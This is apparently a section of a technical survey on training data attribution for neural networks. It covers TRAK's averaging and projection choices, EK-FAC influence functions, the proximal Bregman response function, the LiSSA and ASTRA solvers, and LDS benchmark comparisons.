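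Strictly, the Newton step applies only to the examples each network was trained on, but Park and colleagues use every network to score the whole training set because this gave slightly better results.

They do not average the finished scores. TRAK averages the two factors separately and then multiplies them:

**TRAK(z, q) = [average of φₘ(q)ᵀ (ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹ φₘ(z)] × [average of (1 − cₘ(z))]**

Both averages run over the M networks. Suppose network A trained on an image and network B did not. A gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, so its weight is 0.01, while B's weight is 0.59. The first factor is 6 for A and 2 for B. Multiplying the two factors within each network gives scores of 0.06 and 1.18, which average 0.62, and A contributes only about 5% of that. Averaging each factor across the networks before multiplying gives 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, and A's estimate of the first factor counts as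 much as B's.

The gap between 0.62 and 1.2 is the covariance between the two factors across networks. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that this covariance does not generally shrink as M grows, so the two procedures converge to different numbers. On CIFAR-2, averaging the factors separately gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging finished scores. Park and colleagues say they average the factors separately mainly for numerical stability. The example suggests another reason, because averaging finished scores nearly discards the networks that fit an image well. The order also matters for the kernels, since averaging them across networks before computing one set of scores gave an LDS of only 0.120.

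The last step, soft thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. With a threshold of 0.2, scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 become 0.3, 0 and −0.1. Like the penalty in datamodels, this step assumes that most training examples hardly affect a given query. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where Park and colleagues kept 1,000 non-zero scores per query, but not on either of their two-class tasks.

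### What TRAK costs

The full Hessian requires np² + p³ operations, where p is the number of parameters. TRAK replaces p with k, which reduces this to nk² + k³. The figures below are for one network in the CIFAR-10 setting, with n = 50,000 training examples, k = 20,000 and four bytes per number.

| Item | Grows with | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored training gradients | nk | 4 GB |
| Curvature matrix | k² | 1.6 GB |
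| Forming and inverting the matrix | nk² + k³ | 28 trillion operations |
| Scoring one query, after its gradient | nk | 1 billion multiplications |

Everything in the table is multiplied by M. At k = 15,000, the value for ImageNet, the training gradients take up about 77 gigabytes per network, or 7.7 terabytes for 100 networks. TracInCP's compressed last-layer gradients take up roughly a tenth as much per checkpoint as these do per network.

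The random matrix would also take up more than a terabyte for 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, and multiplying every gradient by it takes npk operations. Park and colleagues wrote a GPU program that generates the entries as needed instead of storing them. This was more than 200 times as fast as generating the matrix in blocks.

TRAK's running time is the time needed to train M networks and make one gradient pass over the data with each. TracInCP usually needs only one training run, but it makes a gradient pass for each of the run's T checkpoints. For a large model, training the M networks is the main expense, and few developers could afford to train a large language model even twice. TRAK can compute scores from a single network, but the LDS is then much lower, at 0.096 on CIFAR-2.

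Park and colleagues tried two ways to save training time on CIFAR-10. The first was to take gradients from several checkpoints of each run, so that they could train fewer networks. The LDS was 0.355 with 100 separate networks and 0.329 with 5 networks and 20 checkpoints from each. The second was to stop training early, although the gradients still have to come from a network that has already learned most of what it will learn. With 100 networks and a smaller k, the LDS was 0.100 after one pass over the data, 0.265 after 10 and 0.308 after 25.

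### Choosing the projection dimension

On CIFAR-2, the LDS rose with k, reached a peak and then fell, even though a larger k adds less noise to the dot products. With more networks in the average, the peak came at a larger k. Park and colleagues suspect that compression acts as regularisation, meaning that it stops the linear model from fitting every detail of the training data.

The case k = n shows why a linear model with too many features is a problem. If the n compressed gradients are linearly independent, Φ is a square, invertible matrix, and Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ is the identity matrix. When the query is a training image, only that image's own score is nonzero. The linear model has enough freedom to fit each image separately, so deleting one does not affect the model's fit to the others. If k exceeds n, ΦᵀΦ has no inverse.

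The usual argument for random projection, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, does not determine how large k should be in TRAK. The lemma guarantees that a modest number of random dimensions roughly preserves the distances between a fixed set of vectors. But TRAK also inverts a matrix built from the compressed vectors, and small errors in directions of low curvature become large after inversion. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that, without damping, compression preserves the influence scores of all training examples only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is about n for a large network. For smaller k, no guarantee with a fixed percentage error is possible.

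Damping relaxes this requirement, so k needs to grow only with the effective dimension. This is the sum of λⱼ / (λⱼ + λ), where λ is the damping and the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. A matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 has rank 5, but with λ = 1 its effective dimension is 2.5, because directions with eigenvalues far below λ add little to the sum. Networks tend to have many such directions. In tests with 5,000 training examples, the error began to fall once k was about as large as the effective dimension.

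Random projection adds another error for unseen queries. Part of a new query's gradient may lie outside the space that the training gradients span. This part contributes nothing in the uncompressed formula, but projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient, so some of it leaks into the scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

However, scores that stay close to the uncompressed formula do not necessarily predict retraining well. Strong damping makes compression almost harmless because it suppresses the directions that compression distorts, but it also discards curvature information. In the same tests, an intermediate damping value usually gave the best LDS. Hu and colleagues recommend first choosing λ by its LDS on a small validation set with a large k, then setting k to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension.

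TRAK as published has no explicit damping. Park and colleagues thought the regularising effect of compression was enough, but sometimes it isn't. *ARIA* (2026), a framework for testing attribution on music models, reports TRAK results for nine combinations of model stage and musical property. For harmony at the finest stage, the result without damping was about −5.5, and any damping between 0.01 and 100 raised it to about +1.3. For timbre at the coarse stage, however, damping made the result worse, lowering it from −3.7 to between −7.9 and −10.

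### Why rankings can survive when magnitudes are wrong

Tong and colleagues analysed how much error each step of TRAK adds relative to the true leave-one-out effect. Their theorems assume that the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples, the data have no extreme outliers, the loss is strongly convex in the model's output, and the curvature matrix is well-conditioned, with no nearly flat directions.

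The analysis compares two extreme cases: a related one, where the query is identical to the training example, and an unrelated one, where the query is independent of the training data. If B is the length of the true parameter vector, the leave-one-out effect is on the order of B²/n in the related case and at most about B/n in the unrelated case. Since B is large in a large model, related examples have a much larger effect than unrelated ones.

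The Newton step is the most accurate part of the method. Its error is smaller than the effect it estimates by a factof about √n, so iterating to the exact minimum would improve the estimate little. Linearisation has an error as large as the effect itself, because the linear model keeps its features fixed, whereas a real network's gradients change when it retrains. But this error is of the order of B²/n for related examples and B/n for unrelated ones, so it does not remove the difference between the two groups. In a simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, linearisation raised the 95th percentile of the effects by a factor of about 1.8 in both groups, but the related examples still ranked above the unrelated ones.

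Projection can destroy this separation. If two gradients point in the same direction, projecting them from d parameters to k dimensions keeps a share k/d of their dot product. The dot product of unrelated gradients is a sum of random positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so it grows only with the square root of the number of terms. Projection therefore shrinks it less, to √(k/d) of its original size. If B = 10, related scores start out 10 times as large as unrelated ones. With k/d = 1/100, related scores shrink by a factor of 100 and unrelated ones by a factor of 10, so the two groups end up the same size. To keep them apart, k must be much larger than d/B².

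The simulation follows this pattern. The table divides the 5th percentile of the related scores by the 95th percentile of the unrelated scores. A ratio above 1 means that about 95% of the related scores are higher than about 95% of the unrelated ones.

| Quantity | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True leave-one-out effect | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 1.49 |
| After projection, k = 75% of d | 1.42 |
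| k = 50% of d | 1.11 |
| k = 25% of d | 0.89 |
| k = 10% of d | 0.42 |

In practice, k is a far smaller share of d than this. For the 300-million-parameter language model that Park and colleagues studied with k = 4,000, it is about one part in 75,000, so B would have to be well above 270 to meet the condition. Averaging can help. Tong and colleagues find that when finished scores are simply averaged over M networks with independent projections, the product Mk, instead of k alone, has to be much larger than d/B². TRAK averages the two factors separately, which leaves a permanent error in the magnitudes but preserves the separation between related and unrelated scores that a single network provides. Soft thresholding can widen this separation, since a suitable threshold sets the unrelated scores to zero and leaves the related ones nonzero.

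Most real queries fall between the two extremes. Under mild conditions, a training example's effect and the errors of each step all scale with the example's correlation with the query. Strongly related examples therefore still stand out, but the order among moderately related ones is unreliable. This makes TRAK better suited to finding a few very influential examples than to ranking the whole training set.

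The theorems do not cover the networks people mostly use TRAK on, because those have far more parameters than training examples. Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of that case, in which a penalty on large parameters makes the curvature matrix invertible and projection shrinks the scores in the same proportions. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 gave qualitatively similar results. Linearisation distorted the magnitudes but kept much of the ranking, the Newton step did little harm, and a small k weakened the ranking.

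## EK-FAC influence functions: approximating curvature layer by layer

TRAK shrinks the curvature matrix by compressing every gradient before building it. Grosse and colleagues kept the gradients at full size and approximated the matrix using Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC), a method from research on faster training. EK-FAC assumes that the matrix has a simple structure, which a computer can store and invert one layer at a time. This let them compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models anyone had previously applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

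### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The training loss curves for two reasons: the loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps the curvature of the loss and treats the outputs as if they were linear in the parameters:

**G = average over training examples of Jᵀ H_out J**

J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter, and H_out contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G omits a term that multiplies the curvature of each output, as a function of the parameters, by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. This term is small for examples that the network already fits well.

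G never has negative eigenvalues because standard losses are convex in the model's outputs. Suppose a model with one parameter θ outputs θ², the target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. At θ = 1, the second derivative of the loss is −4, while the Gauss-Newton value is 4. Dividing by −4 would reverse the sign of every influence score.

For classifiers and language models, G is also the average outer product of each pseudo-gradient with itself. A pseudo-gradient is the gradient computed as if a label drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities were correct. Using the real training labels would give the empirical Fisher matrix, which can be very different. For example, if a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the squared error on the real label is 0.01² = 0.0001. With sampled labels, the wrong class comes up 1% of the time and contributes 0.99²,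 so the average is 0.0099, or 99 times as much.

### A layer's curvature as a product of two small matrices

G has as many entries as the Hessian, so it still needs simplifying. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced an approximation called K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to train networks in fewer steps. K-FAC sets to zero every entry of G that links parameters in different layers, which leaves one block per layer to invert separately.

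K-FAC then simplifies each block. The gradient for a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input x and an error vector δ, as in the shortcut for TracIn's last layer. The curvature that links the weight from input j to output i with the weight from input l to output k is therefore the average of x_j x_l δ_i δ_k. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

**average(x_j x_l δ_i δ_k) ≈ average(x_j x_l) × average(δ_i δ_k)**

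The input averages form a matrix A and the error averages form a matrix S. Their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. This product equals the layer's block of G if the inputs and errors are statistically independent.

Inverting a Kronecker product requires inverting only its two factors. Suppose V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a table with one row per output and one column per input. Multiplying V by the inverse of the large matrix gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹, which takes two ordinary matrix multiplications to compute, without building the large matrix.

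### The eigenvalue correction and damping

Inputs and errors are usually not independent. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and half the examples have x = 2 and δ = 0.5, while the other half have x = 1 and δ = 1. Then x²δ² is 1 for every example, so the true curvature is 1. K-FAC multiplies the average of x² (2.5) by the average of δ² (0.625) and gets 1.56. This makes the weight's contribution to any influence score about a third too small.

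*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced the correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC. Each pair of an eigenvector of A and an eigenvector of S defines one direction in the space of the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature along that direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one from actual pseudo-gradients, which gives the correct value of 1 in the example. For one layer, the computation runs as follows:

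1. Run training data through the model with sampled labels, and average the products of inputs and of errors to get A and S.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S, and store them as the columns of Q_A and Q_S.
3. Run training data through again, rotate each pseudo-gradient D into Q_Sᵀ D Q_A, and average the squares of its entries. The result is a table Λ with one curvature value per weight.
4. Rotate the query's gradient in the same way, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus the damping λ, and rotate the result back.
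5. Take the dot product of this result with each training example's gradient, and add up the products from all layers.

The result is still an approximation when a layer has many weights, because EK-FAC ignores correlations between different directions. Influence functions use the inverse of G, and the 2018 paper points out that a closer match to G does not guarantee a closer match to its inverse.

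Grosse and colleagues set the damping λ for each layer to a tenth of the average entry of Λ. This can damp strongly if a few directions have much higher curvature than the rest. For example, with curvatures of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the average is 2.78 and λ is 0.28. The inverse then magnifies the flattest direction about 36 times as much as the steepest, compared with 1,000 times without damping.

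Language models need one more adjustment because they apply the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word), which makes a passage's gradient a sum of outer products, one per token. The curvature from a 512-token passage would be 512 times that of one token if these products were all unrelated, and 512² times if they were all identical. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as though the tokens were independent, but used the full summed pseudo-gradients in step 3, so the measured curvature along each direction includes the effect of correlations between tokens.

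### The saving for one layer

A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.36 million weights, excluding biases. The table compares the layer's full block of G with the EK-FAC version.

| Quantity | Full block | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 5.6 trillion | 12.4 million |
| Memory at four bytes each | 22 terabytes | 50 megabytes |
| Operations to invert or diagonalise, roughly | 13 billion billion | 29 billion |

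Of the 12.4 million numbers, 9.4 million are in Q_S, 2.4 million in Λ and 0.6 million in Q_A. Together they take up 5.25 times as much memory as the layer's weights. This memory requirement does not depend on the size of the training set, unlike the storage TracIn and TRAK need.

Storing A and S still took too much memory for the 52-billion-parameter model, so Grosse and colleagues split each matrix into two blocks and ignored the entries between them, which halved the memory needed. In a trial on an 810-million-parameter model, this kind of splitting changed the scores only slightly.

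### What the approximation leaves out

If weights in two layers can compensate for each other, removing an example may shift both together, and inverting the curvature layer by layer does not capture this. A benefit of treating layers separately is that each score is a sum of one term per layer, which indicates where in the network a training example acts. In Grosse and colleagues' models, influence was spread about evenly across the layers on average, which is a reason to doubt scores computed from the last layer alone.

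They also computed scores using only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention, embedding and normalisation parameters as fixed. In the smallest GPT-2, the MLP weights make up about 57 million of the 124 million parameters, so a training example that mainly affects the other parameters can get too low a score.

G treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, so the formula cannot describe learning that requires several layers to change together. One example is the formation of induction heads, which are circuits that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

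EK-FAC scores use only the final parameters. Two examples with the same gradient at the end of training get the same score, even if one was used early in the run and the other late. The formula also leaves out the optimiser's bias toward some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for fine-tuning, and they studied only pretrained models.

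### Searching the training data

Steps 1 to 3 happen once per model, and preparing a query takes a few matrix multiplications per layer. Computing the training gradients takes most of the computation. For a whole pretraining corpus, this takes about as much computation as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars for large models in 2023.

TracIn and TRAK avoid repeating this pass by storing compressed training gradients. Grosse and colleagues found that loading full gradients from disk was slower than recomputing them. They also doubted that random projection would work well, because the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important. Instead, they compressed the queries by approximating each layer's table of numbers after step 4 with a rank-32 matrix. For the layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this takes 32 × (768 + 3,072) = 122,880 numbers instead of 2.36 million.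 The approximation caused negligible error in the scores. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory and can be scored in one pass over the training data, but a new batch requires another pass.

Another option is to score only the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the query. This takes far less computation, but it excludes passages related in meaning that share few words with the query. Grosse and colleagues therefore scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages in most of their experiments.

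The resulting scores suggest that deleting any one passage would change little. A score of 1 means adding one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the model's answer by 1. For eight queries to the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Influence was still uneven. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

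### Why the scores match a local re-optimisation better than retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues examined what an influence function computes when the model is not at the unique minimum of its loss in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They started with leave-one-out retraining from the original initialisation and turned it into an influence function in five steps, measuring after each one how far the network's outputs on the training data had moved. The table gives the results from a version of the experiment that used the full Hessian and a small network that predicts the strength of concrete.

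| Change | Name | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters instead of the original initialisation | Warm-start gap | 0.079 |
| Penalise movement away from the trained parameters, as damping does | Proximity gap | 0.002 |
| Replace the training loss with one that the trained model already minimises | Non-convergence gap | 0.082 |
| Replace the network and the loss with local approximations | Linearisation error | 0.000 |
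| Solve the resulting equations approximately | Solver error | 0.017 |

For most of the neural networks tested, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller than the other three differences. In logistic regression, all five differences were small, which fits Koh and Liang's good leave-one-out results with that model.

After the first three changes, the procedure no longer retrains the model in the usual sense. It computes what Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If θˢ denotes the trained parameters, the PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimises

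**(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²**

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the output on training example i has moved from the trained model's output. For a loss of half the squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared change in the output and does not depend on the training label. Minimising the whole expression raises the loss on z while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to their original values.

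Without the term for z, the trained parameters minimise this expression exactly, even if training stopped early. Each Dᵢ has zero slope there, so the part of the Hessian that G omits vanishes and the curvature is exactly G + λI. The damped Gauss-Newton formula is therefore the exact influence function for this objective, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also stresses. It is still a first-order estimate of the effect of removing z completely.

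A model that predicts a single constant shows the difference. Suppose it has 100 training numbers with an average of 10, the loss is half the squared error, and training started at 0 but stopped at 6. One of the numbers is 16. There are several ways to work out the effect of removing it:

| Procedure | Final value | Change from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training from 6 to convergence without the 16 | 9.94 | +3.94 |
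| Minimise the PBRF objective, without damping | 5.90 | −0.10 |
| Apply the influence function | 5.90 | −0.10 |
| Repeat the original run from 0 without the 16, with the same number of steps | 5.96 | −0.04 |

Continuing to train changes the prediction mainly because the model had not finished learning. Bae and colleagues consider this effect a nuisance and argue that an influence function is more useful because it excludes it. However, a developer who retrains from scratch would see the change in the last row. The influence function's estimate of that change has the right sign but is nearly three times too large.

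Influence estimates can match retraining much less closely for real networks. Bae and colleagues removed randomly chosen training images one at a time from a tenth of MNIST and compared the influence estimates with the results of three kinds of re-optimisation. The table shows the rank correlations for changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original initialisation | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
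|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 images per network, so chance alone could produce correlations of 0.4 in either direction. Even so, the estimates clearly track the PBRF and hardly track retraining. Other researchers had called influence functions fragile after similar leave-one-out tests. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise presents the PBRF as a way to justify influence functions without the unrealistic assumptions of the original derivation.

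But the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and top-ranked removal both use retrained models, so a good match to the PBRF does not ensure a good result on either. The problem grows as more data is removed, and LDS experiments usually remove half the training set. As Bae and colleagues deleted larger shares, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew.

### EK-FAC against the older solver

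Before EK-FAC, the usual way to multiply a query's gradient v by the inverse curvature was LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used. It starts with r = v and repeatedly computes

**r ← v + r − α(G + λI) r**

Each iteration estimates G from a fresh batch of data, and αr gradually approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v. To keep the process stable, α has to be smaller than one divided by the highest curvature, which makes progress very slow in flat directions. If the highest curvature is just under 100, α can be 0.01. Along a direction with a curvature of 0.1, each iteration then removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the error takes about 2,300 iterations.

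Stopping early has much the same effect as adding damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives the added damping as 1/(αJ) after J iterations. In the example, stopping after 100 iterations would add a damping of 1, ten times the curvature of the flat direction. Conjugate gradients, another standard solver, performs poorly with the noise from small batches.

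Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and the gradient dot product on small networks for regression and image classification, and on an 810-million-parameter language model. They used the PBRF as the correct answer because retraining the language model would have taken too much compute, and Bae and colleagues' results suggested that retraining was the wrong target anyway. For each small network, Grosse and colleagues scored 500 random training examples, minimised the PBRF objective for each one, and correlated the changes predicted by the scores with those predicted by the PBRF. They repeated this for ten test examples.

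On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over ten queries, even including the time to compute A, S and Λ, because LiSSA has to start again for each query. For the language model, the passages EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

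The comparison with LiSSA is good evidence that EK-FAC inverts the curvature well enough for this purpose. The comparison with the dot product is weaker evidence, because the curvature of the PBRF objective is G + λI, which favours methods that include this matrix. Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the PBRF describes the effects of training.

### ASTRA: using EK-FAC to reach a more exact inverse

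More computation makes LiSSA's answer more accurate, but EK-FAC's error comes from its assumptions, so running it for longer does not help. Wang and colleagues combined the two in a method named ASTRA. It begins with the EK-FAC answer r and repeatedly corrects it:

**r ← r − α(G_EK + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI) r − v]**

G_EK is the EK-FAC approximation, and the expression in square brackets is the remaining error, which is zero when r is correct. ASTRA computes this error with the Gauss-Newton matrix itself, estimated from a batch of data, and uses EK-FAC only to choose the size and direction of the correction. Because EK-FAC already accounts for most of the differences in curvature, flat directions no longer take thousands of iterations, and ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200.

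Wang and colleagues tested the method by retraining. They used small networks on tabular and image data, the convolutional network ResNet-9 on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 passages. For each task, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 10 to 100 models on each half to average out training noise. In total, they fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2 and trained 5,000 to 10,000 models for each of the other tasks.

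With scores from a single model, ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 on many tasks and beat EK-FAC on almost all of them with the same damping. Attribution ensembles often raised ASTRA's LDS to 0.6. Its improvement over EK-FAC was largest on ResNet-9, where the ASTRA ensemble reached 0.6 compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes further assumptions for convolutional layers about how gradients at different positions in an image are related, and ASTRA corrects the resulting error.

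These results qualify Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error is minor. They ran LiSSA for thousands of iterations and compared single retrained networks, so the differences between training runs were much larger than any error in the inverse. The LDS experiment averages the outputs of many retrained models, and an attribution ensemble also averages the scores. This averaging reduces the variation between training runs, so error in the inverse makes up a larger share of the remaining error. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, ASTRA's advantage grew much larger when Wang and colleagues averaged scores over several models.

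Part of the gain comes from flat directions, where the curvature is low. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang and colleagues recomputed the scores using only directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, and the LDS fell as they raised the threshold. Damping also suppresses flat directions, so the setting that Grosse and colleagues used, a tenth of the average curvature, may discard information that would help predict the results of retraining.

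In these experiments, ASTRA needs 200 to 300 iterations for each new query, whereas EK-FAC needs only a few matrix multiplications. Wang and colleagues consider the extra computation small when a user searches the whole training set, because both methods must also compute a gradient for every training example.

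## The 2023 comparison on image and text classifiers

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in March 2023 and used it to compare TRAK with seven older attribution methods, a design many later comparisons follow. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A fourth task was CIFAR-2, their main test bed while designing TRAK.

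For each task, the comparison used 100 random halves of the training data, with five networks trained on each half. It measured the log-odds of the correct class, averaged over the five networks to reduce training noise. Each LDS is an average over 2,000 queries. By the paper's timings, an ImageNet network takes about 17.5 minutes to train on one A100 graphics processor, so the 500 networks for that task needed about six days of computing, three times as long as TRAK itself.

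Park and colleagues adapted the text task to the test by using half of QNLI's training examples and replacing the AdamW optimiser with SGD. They also removed a function that squashes BERT's signals just before the last layer, because it made the outputs level off and lowered the LDS.

### The methods TRAK was up against

The main influence-function baseline used LiSSA with 5,000 iterations and a damping of 0.01. It included only the last layer's parameters, because LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory when more were included. A second version used Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the Hessian's directions of strongest curvature.

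The comparison included TracInCP, with gradients compressed to between 500 and 1,000 numbers, and GAS, its cosine variant. Representation similarity used no gradients. It took the dot product of two examples' features just before the last layer and made it negative if their labels differed.

The other two methods, datamodels and empirical influence, require many trained networks. Empirical influence is the average output of networks trained on subsets that include an example, minus the average output of networks trained on subsets that exclude it.

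### Scores and computing time

The table gives the LDS, with the number of trained networks and the minutes on one A100 in brackets.

| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions (LiSSA) | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5; 3) | 0.056 (100; 100) | – | 0.162 (1,000; 500) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20; 20) | 0.056 (20; 60) | 0.037 (1; 20,000) | 0.199 (5,000; 2,500) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10; 640) | 0.077 (1; 284) | 0.114 (1; 18,000) | 0.344 (20,000; 176,000) |
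| ImageNet | 0.188 (100; 2,920) | 0.008 (1; 76) | 0.037 (20; over 100,000) | 0.145 (30,000; 525,000) |

TRAK scored higher than datamodels on every task and was 125 to 275 times faster. On ImageNet, TRAK took two days and the datamodels took a year. Park and colleagues estimated that TRAK was 100 to 1,000 times faster overall than methods of similar accuracy. However, the datamodels used too few trained networks to score near their best. They can overtake TRAK with more networks, although TRAK also improves with more. TRAK scored 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI with 100 networks.

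The remaining gradient methods did poorly. GAS was indistinguishable from TracIn, and neither Arnoldi iteration nor representation similarity predicted the retrained outputs well. It is unclear whether TracIn or influence functions did better. TracIn was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and behind on QNLI, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Influence functions were ahead on ImageNet, but they used 20 networks while TracIn used one.

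Park and colleagues also checked individual scores on CIFAR-10 against the weights of a datamodel. Across the training images with nonzero weights, the average rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. TRAK was the only gradient method whose scores clearly correlated with the datamodel's weights, but its ranking of individual images was still very different.

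LiSSA starts again for each query, so its running time depends heavily on the number of queries. Park and colleagues timed it on 50 to 100 queries and extrapolated to the whole test set. Their estimate for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 was 20,000 minutes, or two minutes per query. For three queries, LiSSA would therefore take less time than TRAK with 20 networks, though its scores would be much less accurate.

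### Would TRAK still lead on equal terms?

The number of networks does not explain why TRAK scored higher than TracIn on the two CIFAR tasks. Both methods used 20 networks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-2, TRAK scored 0.096 with a single network, compared with 0.056 for TracIn with 100. The comparison is less even on QNLI and ImageNet, where TRAK used 10 and 100 networks respectively and TracIn used one on each.

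TracIn had two other disadvantages. It compressed gradients to 1,000 numbers, which adds an error of about 0.03 to the cosine between two unrelated gradients, compared with about 0.007 for the 20,000 numbers that TRAK kept on CIFAR-10. It also used the gradient of the query's loss, although the test measured log-odds. The loss gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by −(1 − c), a factor from TRAK's derivation in which c is the probability of the correct class. Within one network this factor is the same for every training example, so it doesn't change the ranking. But in an average over several networks or checkpoints, one with c = 0.99 counts a fiftieth as much as one with c = 0.5.

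These disadvantages probably matter less than TracIn's lack of a curvature correction. TRAK without its inverse matrix scored exactly the same as TracIn on CIFAR-2, even though it still used the log-odds gradient of the query and 2,000 numbers per gradient.

The comparison with influence functions is much less even because that baseline used only the last layer. Restricting TRAK to last-layer features cut its LDS from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI, even with 100 networks. Influence functions reached 0.19 on QNLI in the same experiments. Park and colleagues note that the two methods are nearly equivalent when both use only the last layer. TRAK's large lead therefore came mostly from averaging over more networks and from using gradients from the whole network, which LiSSA could not handle.

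The comparison did not include EK-FAC, because Grosse and colleagues published their EK-FAC influence scores five months later. EK-FAC avoids the LiSSA baseline's two main weaknesses, the restriction to the last layer and the slow solve for each query, so the 2023 scores are not evidence that TRAK ranks examples better than EK-FAC. Comparing TRAK's 0.271 on CIFAR-10 with the 0.25 that Wang and colleagues later measured for an EK-FAC ensemble does not settle the question either, because Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-9 on only 3,072 images.

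The test also favours averaging. It compares predictions with the average output of newly trained networks, which gives scores averaged over many networks an advantage over scores that describe one network accurately. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, point out that the LDS cannot evaluate attribution for one specific trained model. They also found that scores from substitute models with the target's general architecture but a different size could approximate the target's scores well. Even models that had never trained on the dataset gave informative scores. A high LDS from 100 other networks is only partly useful to a developer who wants to know why one particular deployed model made a mistake.

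### The dattri benchmark of 2024

Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with their *dattri* library on five pairings of model and dataset. The smallest model was a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on MNIST. The others were an MLP on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, a transformer that generates piano music, and a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare. Each training set had at most 5,000 examples. For the LDS, they trained 50 networks, each on its own random half of the data, and they trained another 50 for the attribution ensembles.

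For logistic regression, no method did better than influence functions. TRAK matched them with 10 or 50 models but did worse with one. The theory predicts this for such a simple model. All the methods, including TracIn, did better than random scores.

The ranking changed on the MLP. The LDS of most methods fell sharply, and TRAK with 50 models came first by a wide margin, though TracIn and two of the influence-function solvers still did better than random. On the three larger models, only TRAK reached a substantial LDS, and only with an ensemble. Repeating the measurements on the MLP and ResNet-9 with five random seeds, and with five different sets of subsets, changed the scores little, except for methods with scores close to zero.

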